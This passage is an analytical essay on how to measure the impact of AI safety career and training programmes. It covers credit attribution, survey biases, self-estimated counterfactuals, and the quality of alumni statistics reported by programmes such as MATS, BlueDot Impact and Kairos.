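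Sempere shows how much such choices can change a cost estimate. In an invented example, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a small charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity is much cheaper per vaccination than the government either way, but two evaluators who divided the government differently could not compare their figures.

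The calculation also requires knowing whether the person would have entered AI safety under every possible combination of programmes, including none. Three programmes have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. Surveys in which people list several influences on their careers show which programmes reached them, but not which combinations would have been enough. Someone who finds it hard to guess what they would have done without one fellowship is unlikely to give reliable answers about a thousand combinations.

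### What a funder deciding on a grant needs to know

A funder deciding whether to renew a fellowship's grant wants to know what will be lost if the fellowship closes. The fellowship's fair share of past recruits doesn't measure that loss, as the worked case shows once we add invented costs. Suppose that for each such student the group costs $10,000, the call $1,000 and the fellowship $30,000, and that the funder values a recruit at $240,000.

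| Programmes funded | Cost | Value of recruit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group, call and fellowship | $41,000 | $240,000 | $199,000 |
| Group and call | $11,000 | $240,000 | $229,000 |
| Group and fellowship | $40,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| Group only | $10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |

The fellowship's Shapley share is a sixth of $240,000, or $40,000, which is more than its $30,000 cost. A funder who paid for every programme whose share exceeded its cost would keep the fellowship, although dropping it would lose no recruits. Counterfactual credit can also mislead a funder, because the call and the fellowship each have a credit of zero, but cancelling both for that reason would lose the recruit. The funder needs to compare whole sets of programmes, as in the table.

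Alice and Bob's case shows the same problem with shares. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the joint project and can't take it back. Alice can complete the project and produce 15 units, or fund a separate project that produces 10 and leave Bob's money wasted. If she credits herself with only half of the 15 units, she will compare 7.5 with 10 and choose the separate project, which produces 5 fewer units in total. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a related objection to the view that each person's contribution is a share of the total benefit.

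Defenders of Shapley values reply that this misapplies them. Once Bob has paid, his money is part of the situation Alice faces, and all 15 units depend on her. This is right, but counterfactual reasoning gives the same answer, so the Shapley value adds something only while other people's decisions are still open. They often are, because funders face the same choices year after year. If Alice always completes whatever Bob starts, Bob can commit early to his favourite projects and rely on her to pay the rest.

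A comment on Savoie's post gives a similar example. GiveWell spends $6 on research, another charity spends $6 on promoting it, and donors give $10 as a result. Neither would have raised anything alone. If GiveWell will do the research even without the promotion, a donor should fund the promotion, because $6 brings in $10. If GiveWell will do the research only when someone promotes it, the donor should fund neither, because the two together cost $12. A donor large enough to pay for both should judge them together. Coefficient Giving is often such a donor, since it funds many of the programmes that train people for AI safety work.

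### How career advisers have adjusted their figures

Career advisers have mostly tried to estimate their counterfactual impact rather than a fair share of the credit. 80,000 Hours began by counting "significant plan changes". Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) assumed that each change shifted more than 20% of a person's work and lasted about four years, until their next major career decision. On that basis, 80,000 Hours had redirected at least 85 years of work, using 13 years of its own labour and £147,000. The 20% measured how much a person's plans had changed, not how much of the change was due to 80,000 Hours.

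80,000 Hours later rated each plan change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan change" points. According to 80,000 Hours (2019), the rating depended on how likely the change was to have happened anyway, and on how much more good the person would do because of 80,000 Hours. Advisers also allowed for the chance that the person would have moved to an equally good role later. These adjustments could cut the estimated value by less than 20% in some cases and by more than 80% in others.

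By the end of 2018, before a few downgrades and negative ratings, the totals were:

| Rating | Plan changes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

One person accounted for about a sixth of the points, and 21 people for nearly half, so the total depended heavily on what 80,000 Hours believed about a few careers. In one case, a Harvard law student had planned to work in corporate law and donate, or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and introduced the student to people in the field, which led to an internship and a job offer at an Oxford research centre. Both the student and 80,000 Hours thought this path quite unlikely without the advice. But the researchers who then guided the student also helped, and 80,000 Hours described itself as only partly responsible for such changes, even when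 they would not have happened without it.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, later asked some of the people behind the top-rated plan changes in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some described a significantly smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports Cotra's estimate that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on these changes by a factor of two. Five changes rated 100 or more failed the stricter standard that 80,000 Hours then adopted. It thought it had been too optimistic mainly about people who already had ties to effective altruism, because others in the movement often helped them change careers too. For those people, as with the call in the worked case, something else might have had the same effect as the advice.

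An error of that size matters to the case for funding the work. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical career change rated 100 points added at least a year of work about as valuable as its own staff's, and had taken 0.45 years of staff time and $45,000. If the true gain was half a year, it barely exceeded the staff time. 80,000 Hours replaced the points with two new systems, one of which examines the most valuable changes in depth. The organisation no longer takes people at their word when they say its advice changed the direction of their careers.

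Animal Advocacy Careers measures its results in "importance- and counterfactuals-adjusted placements", or ICAPs. One ICAP is roughly the value of making a top candidate appear from nowhere and take an average job at an effective animal charity. Its *Program 1 achievements*, which covers 2021 and the first half of 2022, counts 2.7 ICAPs from eight people who found jobs through its job board and 1.4 from four people whom its recruiters had encouraged to apply, or about a third of an ICAP per placement in both cases. The discount reflects the candidate's value to the movement as well as the chance that they would have come anyway, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of them would have come anyway.

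The charity bases these estimates on interviews about how people were looking for work and whether they heard about the job elsewhere. One political science graduate found a research job through the charity's job board and later saw it advertised by Effective Altruism France, so the job board alone may have made little difference. But the graduate had never seriously considered research for animals before taking the charity's online course, and might not have applied without it. Asking only where else someone saw the job advertised would miss the course's possible influence.

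The graduate had used both the charity's course and its job board. If each service counted the whole placement, the charity would count one person twice. The same can happen between organisations, because ICAPs adjust for what would have happened without the charity but don't divide the remaining credit. If a candidate needed both the charity's course and a local group's encouragement, each organisation would claim the full value of the placement based on the candidate's honest interview answers.

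## Surveys of what influenced people in the field

A funder can ask a programme's alumni what it did for them, or ask people who already do useful work how they got there. Coefficient Giving took the second approach in 2020, when it was called Open Philanthropy, and again in 2023. Because these surveys cover many programmes at once, they give some idea of which ones people remember as important.

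### Who took part in 2020

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey of about 200 people. Most were doing or considering work to protect the long-run future, which included preventing pandemics and building the effective altruism movement as well as reducing risks from AI.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by asking well-connected advisers in each area to recommend people whose careers looked unusually valuable. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being permanently shut out of the field. Open Philanthropy wanted people who had become prominent since mid-2017 and who knew effective altruism, or someone in the movement, well enough that a long, personal questionnaire wouldn't seem strange. Of the 242 people it invited, 217 replied. It offered them $200 each, and the questionnaire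 probably took about three hours.

The requirement of familiarity or close ties partly determined the result. A researcher who had come to AI safety through a computer science department and knew nobody in effective altruism was unlikely to be invited. The survey is therefore more useful for comparing the movement's own programmes than for showing how many people needed any of them to enter the field.

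The research group Rethink Priorities runs a broader survey, the EA Survey, which anyone in the effective altruism movement can fill in. About ten times as many people took it in 2020 as took Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, found that 44% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, against about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. Open Philanthropy's respondents were also much more engaged with the movement, but the two groups had studied science and technology at similar rates.

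The EA Survey can't show how many people reach AI safety without effective altruism, because its respondents belong to the movement too. But it helps date the evidence. Only about a quarter of its most engaged respondents joined after 2017, so becoming this engaged usually takes some years. Open Philanthropy tried to survey recent arrivals, but its respondents had first heard of these ideas in 2015 on average. Rose thinks most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018.

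### How the question changed the answer

Open Philanthropy first used open-ended questions, asking respondents to list whatever had raised their expected positive impact, from their teenage years onward, above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. Respondents then picked the four most important items. A little under half of the 867 answers they picked clearly involved effective altruism or related ideas and communities. The others included a supportive family and an altruistic temperament.

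Respondents then saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 point if it had helped slightly, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot, and gave hindrances the corresponding negative scores. Finally, respondents chose the three influences from the list that had helped them most.

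The rankings depended on whether respondents worked from a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list, but 13th or 15th without it. In its own analysis, Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it with programmes it had funded. Local and student groups came first or joint first without the list, but fourth or seventh with it. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves by putting one organisation, work or group among the four most important influences on their lives, then passing it over for another that was not in their four.

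According to Rose, the influences that did well whichever way Open Philanthropy asked were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (which runs the movement's main conferences), local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The best-performing influences got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than a tenth of the total. Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought it plausible that a few programmes mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest.

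University groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the impact that respondents attributed to groups of all kinds. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55%. These shares are not adjusted for a group's size or cost, or for how many of its members would have found the ideas without it. A student at Oxford in those years could also have met researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, so the group there may have reached many promising people and still changed fewer careers than a small group somewhere more isolated.

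Open Philanthropy also calculated results that gave more weight to people whose careers it considered more valuable. OpenAI did far better in these results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit it with increasing their impact. This is very weak evidence about recruitment, since a job can be the most important influence on someone's career without having drawn them into the field.

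The questionnaire asked whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing, but the published rankings rely on how often people listed or mentioned an influence and how highly they rated it. Someone could give a book the full 10 points and still believe a friend would have explained the same ideas to them a month later.

On average, respondents first encountered these ideas at age 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. This suggests they would have preferred an earlier start, but someone who heard the same arguments at 16 might have lost interest before university.

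### The 2023 survey

Bergal published part of the 2023 results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and training organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Each respondent named the four things that had most influenced their career path, without being shown a list. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The table gives some of the individual answers.

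| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Machine learning bootcamps at Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
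| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, whereas the 2020 survey mostly reported shares of all answers. If each respondent in 2023 named four things, university groups made up about 6% of all answers, even though a quarter of respondents named them.

The courses and fellowships that now receive much of the funding for AI safety training barely appear in the answers, which mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. MATS was new then, so its low figure is weak evidence of its effect today. Likewise, funders can't use the 25% figure for university groups to judge what such groups do now. Bergal warns against using the results as up-to-date evidence and thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly than through effective altruism.

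Bergal also acknowledges that the survey team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run such programmes. People found through a programme are more likely to name it. The funder's own questions may also have reminded respondents of its grantees. The 2020 results suggest that this effect can be large when people choose from a list, and the open question should have reduced it. Even so, 14 people in 2023 named the funder itself. Bergal's team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the published figures are uncorrected.

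The 60% figure also depends on what the grants paid for. If 80,000 Hours would have found other donors, it would have influenced the same careers without the grant. To estimate what its own money achieved, a funder has to ask what the programme would have done without the grant, as well as what the person would have done without the programme.

### Asking only people who entered

Rose describes the 2020 data as mostly about success stories. It contains very little about people who started moving towards the field and turned away, or who might have entered in other circumstances. The 2023 survey also drew on people who were working in the field or seemed likely to. This selection makes it hard to infer what a programme caused, even if every respondent remembers perfectly.

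Suppose 1,000 students already worry about AI, and 800 of them join their university's AI safety group. A tenth of the members and a tenth of the non-members later enter the field. A survey of these 100 entrants would find that 80 had been in the group, and many of them would sincerely name it as an important influence because they made their friends there. Yet the group recruited nobody, since members were no more likely to enter than the others. To discover this, a researcher would need data on the 900 students who did not enter, and the survey would not reach them.

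Sampling only successes also hides harm. If a pushy group drove away 30 students who would have become researchers, those students would be missing from the sample. For this reason, Rose expected the 2020 survey to reveal less about people who were put off, although it could still find those who were partly put off but stayed.

A survey can also give a programme too little credit. When respondents were asked in 2020 for their largest influences, specific people they had talked to received about 30% of the credit among categorised answers. If a university group persuades one student, who then persuades a friend, the friend may name only the student. People may also forget an early talk that first made the subject seem respectable, or leave it out because they can name only four things.

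### Would they have entered later?

The testimonials that Bergal collected give more detail than a ranking would. Bergal asked people which influences had been most important or counterfactual. "Important" and "counterfactual" can refer to different events, and the answers mix several kinds of effect.

Adam Kaufman, who took a job at Redwood Research after a reading group, a retreat and MATS, had believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. He thinks that being around people who planned safety careers was "probably necessary" for him to consider one seriously. Without the Harvard club, he imagines, he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do. This is some evidence that recruitment brought him into the field, but a confused student growing more worried about AI might have entered it another way a year or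 two later. He also thinks that a conversation with Redwood's head at the retreat probably got him his present job, but without it he might still have worked on safety somewhere else.

Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for the transition to go well, but he didn't know anyone worked on this. He calls being connected with the safety community at Harvard "really counterfactual". Later, someone he met at a workshop offered him a post teaching at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp. That led to an internship, during which he met the colleague who later offered him his job. He says the workshop brought "a major acceleration" to his career. Someone with his convictions would probably have discovered the field eventually, so the Harvard connection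 may also have mostly sped up his entry, though possibly by several years.

Catherine Brewer's six-month head start, thanks to friends at Oxford, looks like the clearest case of speed-up. But Brewer adds that it led to a summer fellowship, which was followed by a GovAI fellowship and, at graduation, an application to Open Philanthropy. Without the head start, Brewer might have done the same things half a year later, or might have graduated before becoming interested and taken another job. A short delay at 20 can therefore make no difference to the field or lose it a whole career, and the person may not know which would have happened.

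Bergal chose these people because they were doing work that seemed valuable, and all of them are still in the field. Nadeau and Brewer also work for Coefficient Giving, which funds the programmes that influenced them, so they are not disinterested, though they may describe their own careers accurately.

### Can people estimate their own counterfactual?

Other fields also rely on self-reported counterfactuals. Energy companies that subsidise insulation or efficient appliances often try to count "free riders", customers who would have bought the products anyway, by asking them. This method can be tested where a randomised trial provides an independent estimate of what customers would have done without the subsidy.

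Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, ran 40 trials with 20 participants each. In each trial, ten randomly chosen participants watched a seven-minute video about organ donation. They rated either their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it, then estimated the ratings they would have given without the video. Subtracting the estimated ratings from the actual ones gave the viewers' own estimate of the video's effect, and comparing viewers with the ten people who had not watched it gave the experimental estimate.

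The two estimates were close. The video raised knowledge by 1.27 standard deviations, a large effect, and attitudes by 0.32, a small one. Across all 40 trials, the viewers' estimates were on average 0.12 lower than the experimental ones, a gap that chance could explain. Neither the participants' education nor the order of the questions made a detectable difference.

However, the data were consistent with errors ranging from an overestimate of 0.08 to an underestimate of 0.32, which is as large as the video's whole effect on attitudes. The test also concerned group averages, so some viewers could have guessed far too high and others far too low. Viewers only had to remember what they had thought a few minutes earlier, and Mueller and Gaus suggest that they may have done so instead of imagining an alternative. In an earlier study, Mueller and Gaus had found self-estimates less accurate for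 behaviour than for attitudes, and explained that behaviour depends on many factors that people find hard to weigh against one another. A career depends on even more factors, which act over several years.

Evidence from jobs and businesses is less encouraging. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business plan competition that awarded winners an average of $50,000. The competition was also an experiment, so McKenzie could compare what people believed with what the money did. Winners overestimated how much it had helped their firms survive and grow. The control group judged fairly accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. Participants' answers also did not show which groups gained most. If fellows resemble these winners, they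 would overstate a fellowship's effect, and their answers would give little guidance on whom to admit.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, used a much larger experiment, in which an American job-training programme for disadvantaged people randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites in the late 1980s. Around 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether the programme had helped them get a job or perform better at work. The researchers used the experiment to estimate how much different kinds of participants had gained, and found little sign that those who had gained more were more likely to say the programme had helped.

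The participants' answers did vary with other things, such as whether their earnings had risen since before the programme, how they were now doing at work, and what type of training they had received. Smith and colleagues suggest that participants reason like amateur scientists, comparing their lives before and after or assuming that a more expensive service must have helped more. They also suggest that participants may have judged correctly by their own standards, since a programme can help someone in ways that don't appear in earnings over a fixed period.

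People in AI safety can take both shortcuts, since they can compare their jobs before and after a fellowship and may be impressed by how much a programme spent on them. Aric Floyd, who presents videos about AI, told Bergal that the resources spent on each person at a 2022 workshop seemed absurd, and that he took this as a sign that it was worthwhile for him in particular to think about the problem. His account doesn't show whether the expense changed his mind or made the workshop easier to remember as the turning point.

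People do not always misjudge a programme's effects. In one study, Jakiela and colleagues tested cash grants and training for young people in Nairobi and reported that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did, which is the outcome closest to a career choice. But choosing between running a small business and taking a job in a city one knows may be easier to reason about than whether one would have heard of a new research field from somebody else.

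The wording of the question can reduce some errors. Graham and Coppock (2021) studied questions that ask people how much some information changed their opinion, which people tend to exaggerate. In their experiments, people exaggerated substantially less if they first stated their present opinion. They also proposed asking people for their opinion and then asking what they would have answered without the information. Applied to a fellowship, this would mean asking alumni where they work now and then where they would be working without the fellowship. Asking directly whether the fellowship changed their career gives them no reason to think about the other routes they might have taken.

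## What training programmes report about their alumni

A training programme knows exactly whom it admitted and can find out where those people work now, which gives it an advantage over anyone surveying the whole field. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, which has run research projects for newcomers since 2018. She used AI tools to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's own pages.

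| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about its methods next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A cost per outcome that included staff and overheads | 1 |

Every programme that discussed what its participants would otherwise have done relied on the participants' own estimates. None had published anything on whether employers could have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters did not blame individual organisers, since most programmes are small and fast, and the people who run them usually lack evaluation training and spare time. But funders had by then put at least $70 million into such programmes.

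### Whom the percentages count

In a call for applications for summer 2026, MATS said that it had had 446 fellows so far and that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement of the same round, MATS limited the 80% to alumni who graduated before 2025. Leaving out recent graduates makes sense. But multiplying 446 by 80% would give about 357 alumni in the field, a figure MATS has not claimed.

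BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. BlueDot also claims more than 10,000 alumni, and a quarter of those would be over 2,500 people. On the same page, it puts the number of people working to make AI go well at "only a few thousand". Either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course, or the 25% is based on only some graduates, or it includes jobs that BlueDot doesn't count as part of the field.

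LASR Labs, a research programme in London, reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work, gave its figure of 70% in an appeal for donations. Talos also published the count, 58 of 83 alumni, so readers can see how few people it would take to change the percentage.

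Survey results also depend on who replied. MATS is one of the two programmes that published a response rate. In its alumni survey of about 2024, 46% replied, and 30% of those said they would have taken part without a stipend. The true share would be 14% if none of the other alumni would have done so, and 68% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers went well may be more likely to reply, and the survey doesn't show by how much.

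ML4Good, which runs short, intensive AI safety bootcamps, asks applicants to promise to complete its follow-up surveys. In 2026 it published an assessment with a response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who hadn't replied, and a full cost per outcome. It had chosen its measures of success before the alumni survey, though not before the bootcamps. ML4Good had earlier used the assessment in a funding application, and one of its staff said that Thomas-Walters's audit had nudged it to publish. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good aimed to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

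Programmes can avoid the problem of missing replies by looking people up. Kairos, which supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large part-time research programme, used an AI agent to search all its past programme records for participants who now had full-time safety jobs. Staff then checked each case by hand against what they considered a fairly high bar. Kairos (2026) reported finding around 80 people this way, in its announcement of a $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It called the search a "shallow retrospective" and the count a conservative estimate.

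Kairos's count of 80 is probably more reliable than BlueDot's 25%, because Kairos explained how it decided whom to include. But the count isn't given as a share of everyone Kairos has taught. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round, so 80 is probably a small share. Many of those people have also had little time to find a job, since SPAR has grown fivefold under Kairos.

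For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and found that the average fellowship kept people in the field at about the same rate as MATS. He used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety, and called the results directional. The sample includes only alumni who list their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to banking has less reason to list it than someone applying for safety jobs, so the measured rate may be too high.

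Clay also estimated that around 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, but outside their safety teams. People disagree about whether such jobs reduce the danger from AI or add to it, and the estimate doesn't measure their effect.

### What alumni would otherwise have done

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". The most common answer, given by 24%, was doing independent research without a mentor on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Another 21% said they would most likely be working at a technology company on something else, 13% doing alignment research with a mentor, and 13% taking classes.

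MATS told scholars to pick the one category that fitted best, but described the question as allowing several answers when it reported the results. If each scholar gave one answer, 37% said they would have spent the winter on alignment research anyway. If some gave more than one, the share could be as low as 24%.

The question covers a single winter, and the effect on a career could be larger or smaller. Without MATS, a scholar who would have written ordinary software until March might still have joined a safety team by September, while one who would have researched alone might have run out of money and given up. One actual scholar expected to have done the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running at the same time, or PhD research if Astra had not existed either. Closing MATS alone would probably have changed little for that person in the short run.

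MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the alumni survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Pooling these two answers makes the result hard to interpret. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, MATS was necessary for somewhere between about 16% of the publications (if everyone in the 78% answered "possibly") and about 62% (if everyone answered "probably"). Someone who would not have written a particular paper without MATS might also still have had a career in the field.

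BlueDot Impact offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. To separate new entrants from people already in the field, it estimated from the applications that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for the 342 online and surveyed them, and concluded that 123 (36%) now worked on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

| Group | People |
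|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when accepted | 18 |
| Applied with no interest in a safety career, now in the field | 20 |
| Applied with tentative plans for a safety career, now in the field | 85 |
| Not working full-time on AI safety in 2024 | 219 |

BlueDot compared the 20 people's original plans with what they had done since, and believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By the end of the same article, BlueDot counts all 20 this way. Even 20 people would be less than a fifth of the increase. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field, and BlueDot claims only to have accelerated their careers.

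This is better evidence than a placement rate alone, because BlueDot recorded people's intentions when they applied, so it doesn't rely on participants remembering how interested they were in 2022. The method still assumes that people who were not interested in January 2022 would have stayed uninterested for two years without the course. But ChatGPT came out that November, and many people began thinking about AI risk for the first time.

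BlueDot did not report how many of the 342 had started with no interest. If 40 had, half of them entered the field, which would be hard to explain without the course. If 200 had, a tenth of them did, and other influences become a more plausible explanation.

BlueDot also admits that in 2022 it didn't know who attended each session or did the reading. Some of the 123 may have accepted a place but hardly taken part, in which case the course is unlikely to have caused their career change. The course may also have had a larger effect on those who did attend than the average effect.

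Kairos accepts that it is harder to be sure how many of its 80 people would have found their jobs anyway. It still attributes a large fraction of the jobs mainly to its own work, because it works with people early on, many of them had taken part in no other organisation's safety programmes, and participants answered surveys before and after. No other programme can have brought in someone who took part only in Kairos's, but Coefficient Giving's surveys found that people also give much of the credit to friends, books and conversations. A student may also have used only Kairos's programmes because they were good enough, and might have joined a BlueDot course if Kairos had not existed.

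### The cost of each researcher

According to the audit, AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It had been running on between $60,000 and $300,000 a year and had never received a grant from a major funder. When the money was about to run out, its organisers asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its impact. AI Safety Camp then told potential donors that, according to a preliminary result, it created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding.

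If the estimate is right, the camp was very cheap, since an organisation might pay a researcher several times as much for one year's work. The estimate's weak point is its claim that the camp "created" these researchers. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the cost per new researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. Arb itself warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more active afterwards might not have needed it.

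*This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, the organisers' appeal for donations, drew a comment from someone who had received a grant to continue work begun at the camp. He wrote that the assessment of the camp seemed mostly to ask alumni what they had thought of it and what they were doing now. Many had liked it and now worked in the field, which the commenter already knew from colleagues. The assessment's records had omitted his grant until he pointed it out, so the count may have missed other successes.

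By BlueDot's figures, its 2022 course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 for 342 students. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, or £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot considers new entrants. If "most" of those 20 means only 11, the cost is nearly £14,000 each, about ten times the lowest estimate. None of these estimates accounts for how much sooner the other 85 people may have entered the field.

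MATS depends on experienced researchers who volunteer as mentors, and in winter 2023–24 it asked them what they were giving up. Of these mentors, 95% said that taking one more scholar would have left them less time for their own projects, and three-quarters said they would otherwise have spent their mentoring time on the same research they did outside MATS. A full account of what it takes to bring in a researcher would include the work these mentors gave up, although some of them also got help from scholars on their own projects.

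### Selection reported as effect

Thomas-Walters's main criticism is that a programme may report a selection effect as the result of its training. Suppose 400 people apply to a fellowship, 60 of them would enter AI safety whatever happens, and the mentors identify and pick exactly those 60. The fellowship could then report that 100% of its alumni work in the field, although it had no effect on whether any of them did.

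No programme selects that well, but the strongest ones try hard. MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants for winter 2023–24, and some mentors accepted fewer than 3%. It told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew as much about AI safety as someone who had completed BlueDot's alignment course, had done research at postgraduate level, and wanted a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Of those accepted, 40% had a perfect score on a programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. People like this would probably have done better than the average applicant without any help. Some MATS alumni will also be BlueDot alumni because of these requirements, so both programmes can count them.

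At the end of MATS, mentors judged that 41% of the 56 scholars they assessed could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and that 77% could write a paper for a leading conference as first author. The mentors knew the scholars' work well, but without the same judgements from the first week, these figures don't show how much MATS improved the scholars' ability.

Thomas-Walters thought the most significant evidence was that 30% of MATS alumni would have come without a stipend. She argued that people so keen to do the research are the most likely to have found a way into the field anyway. In an earlier survey, after MATS's summer 2023 programme, 35% of alumni said they would have come unpaid. Partly for this reason, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take about 18 more scholars.

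The evidence for Thomas-Walters's conclusion is weaker than it looks. When MATS asked some alumni why they would have accepted so little, they mentioned savings, other funding and jobs to go back to. They also mentioned that MATS already gave them housing, food and an office. Alumni answered after finishing the programme, when they knew how valuable it was. Willingness to come unpaid can even be a sign that MATS had a large effect, if a scholar had no other way to work with a particular mentor. How little alumni would have accepted shows how much they valued MATS, but it is weak evidence of what they would have done if MATS had not existed.

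BlueDot's 2022 course rejected only about a quarter of its applicants, so BlueDot's selection of applicants can explain less of the result than it could in a more selective programme. But the applicants had still chosen to apply. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested in the subject, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused.

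Clay's comparison of nine fellowships is consistent with the charge that fellows would have entered the field anyway, but does not prove it. If the fellowships choose from much the same pool of committed applicants, similar shares of their alumni will stay in the field even if the fellowships make no difference. The shares would also be similar if all nine helped about equally. Clay called the number of people who would have entered without a fellowship "The Golden Egg" and publicly asked someone to estimate it. According to Thomas-Walters, nobody had done so.

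### How the programmes reply

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, answered that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it was never meant to be the deciding factor in every hire. It chooses the strongest applicants because they will do the most with a mentor and computing power. Kidd added that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a full-time job at a safety organisation, so fellows who could have got such a job straight away would presumably have taken it.

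This is a good reason to think that MATS helps many fellows at the moment they join, but it doesn't show how long they would otherwise have waited for a job. If the aim is to get people into the field sooner, the share of alumni now in the field is the wrong measure of success, because it doesn't measure how much sooner they entered. The alumni survey has some evidence about speed, but only for publications. According to Kidd, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by between one and six months.

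Individual cases suggest the gains can be larger. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of the research organisation Timaeus, thinks something like its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Thomas-Walters welcomed Kidd's emphasis on speed, because a programme can easily observe how long people take to get their first safety job and could compare that with the time taken by applicants it rejected. Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated analysis of its impact.

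Others pointed out that selecting people can be useful in itself, because an organisation with few staff and hundreds of applicants may save a lot of work by interviewing people whom a competitive fellowship has already tested. On this view, part of the selection effect is a service to employers. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested measuring the value of this service by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

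Saving employers staff time is worth much less than a placement figure implies. If a fellowship saves an employer three weeks of staff time and the employer would eventually have hired the same person, the field has gained three weeks of work rather than a researcher. If alumni are hired ahead of equally good people who were never fellows because of the fellowship's reputation, the fellowship also displaces those people.

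Someone who has assessed hundreds of applicants to ML4Good and similar programmes objected to judging them by averages. A bootcamp of 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who the assessor expects will often do more good than the other 12 combined. It admits the rest partly because nobody can be sure who the three will be. A programme could then be well worth its cost even if most of its alumni leave the field. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive people are also the most likely to have found a job without the programme. Both can be right, because bringing an exceptional researcher into the field only six months early could still be worth more than bringing in an average one permanently, but only if the difference between them is very large.

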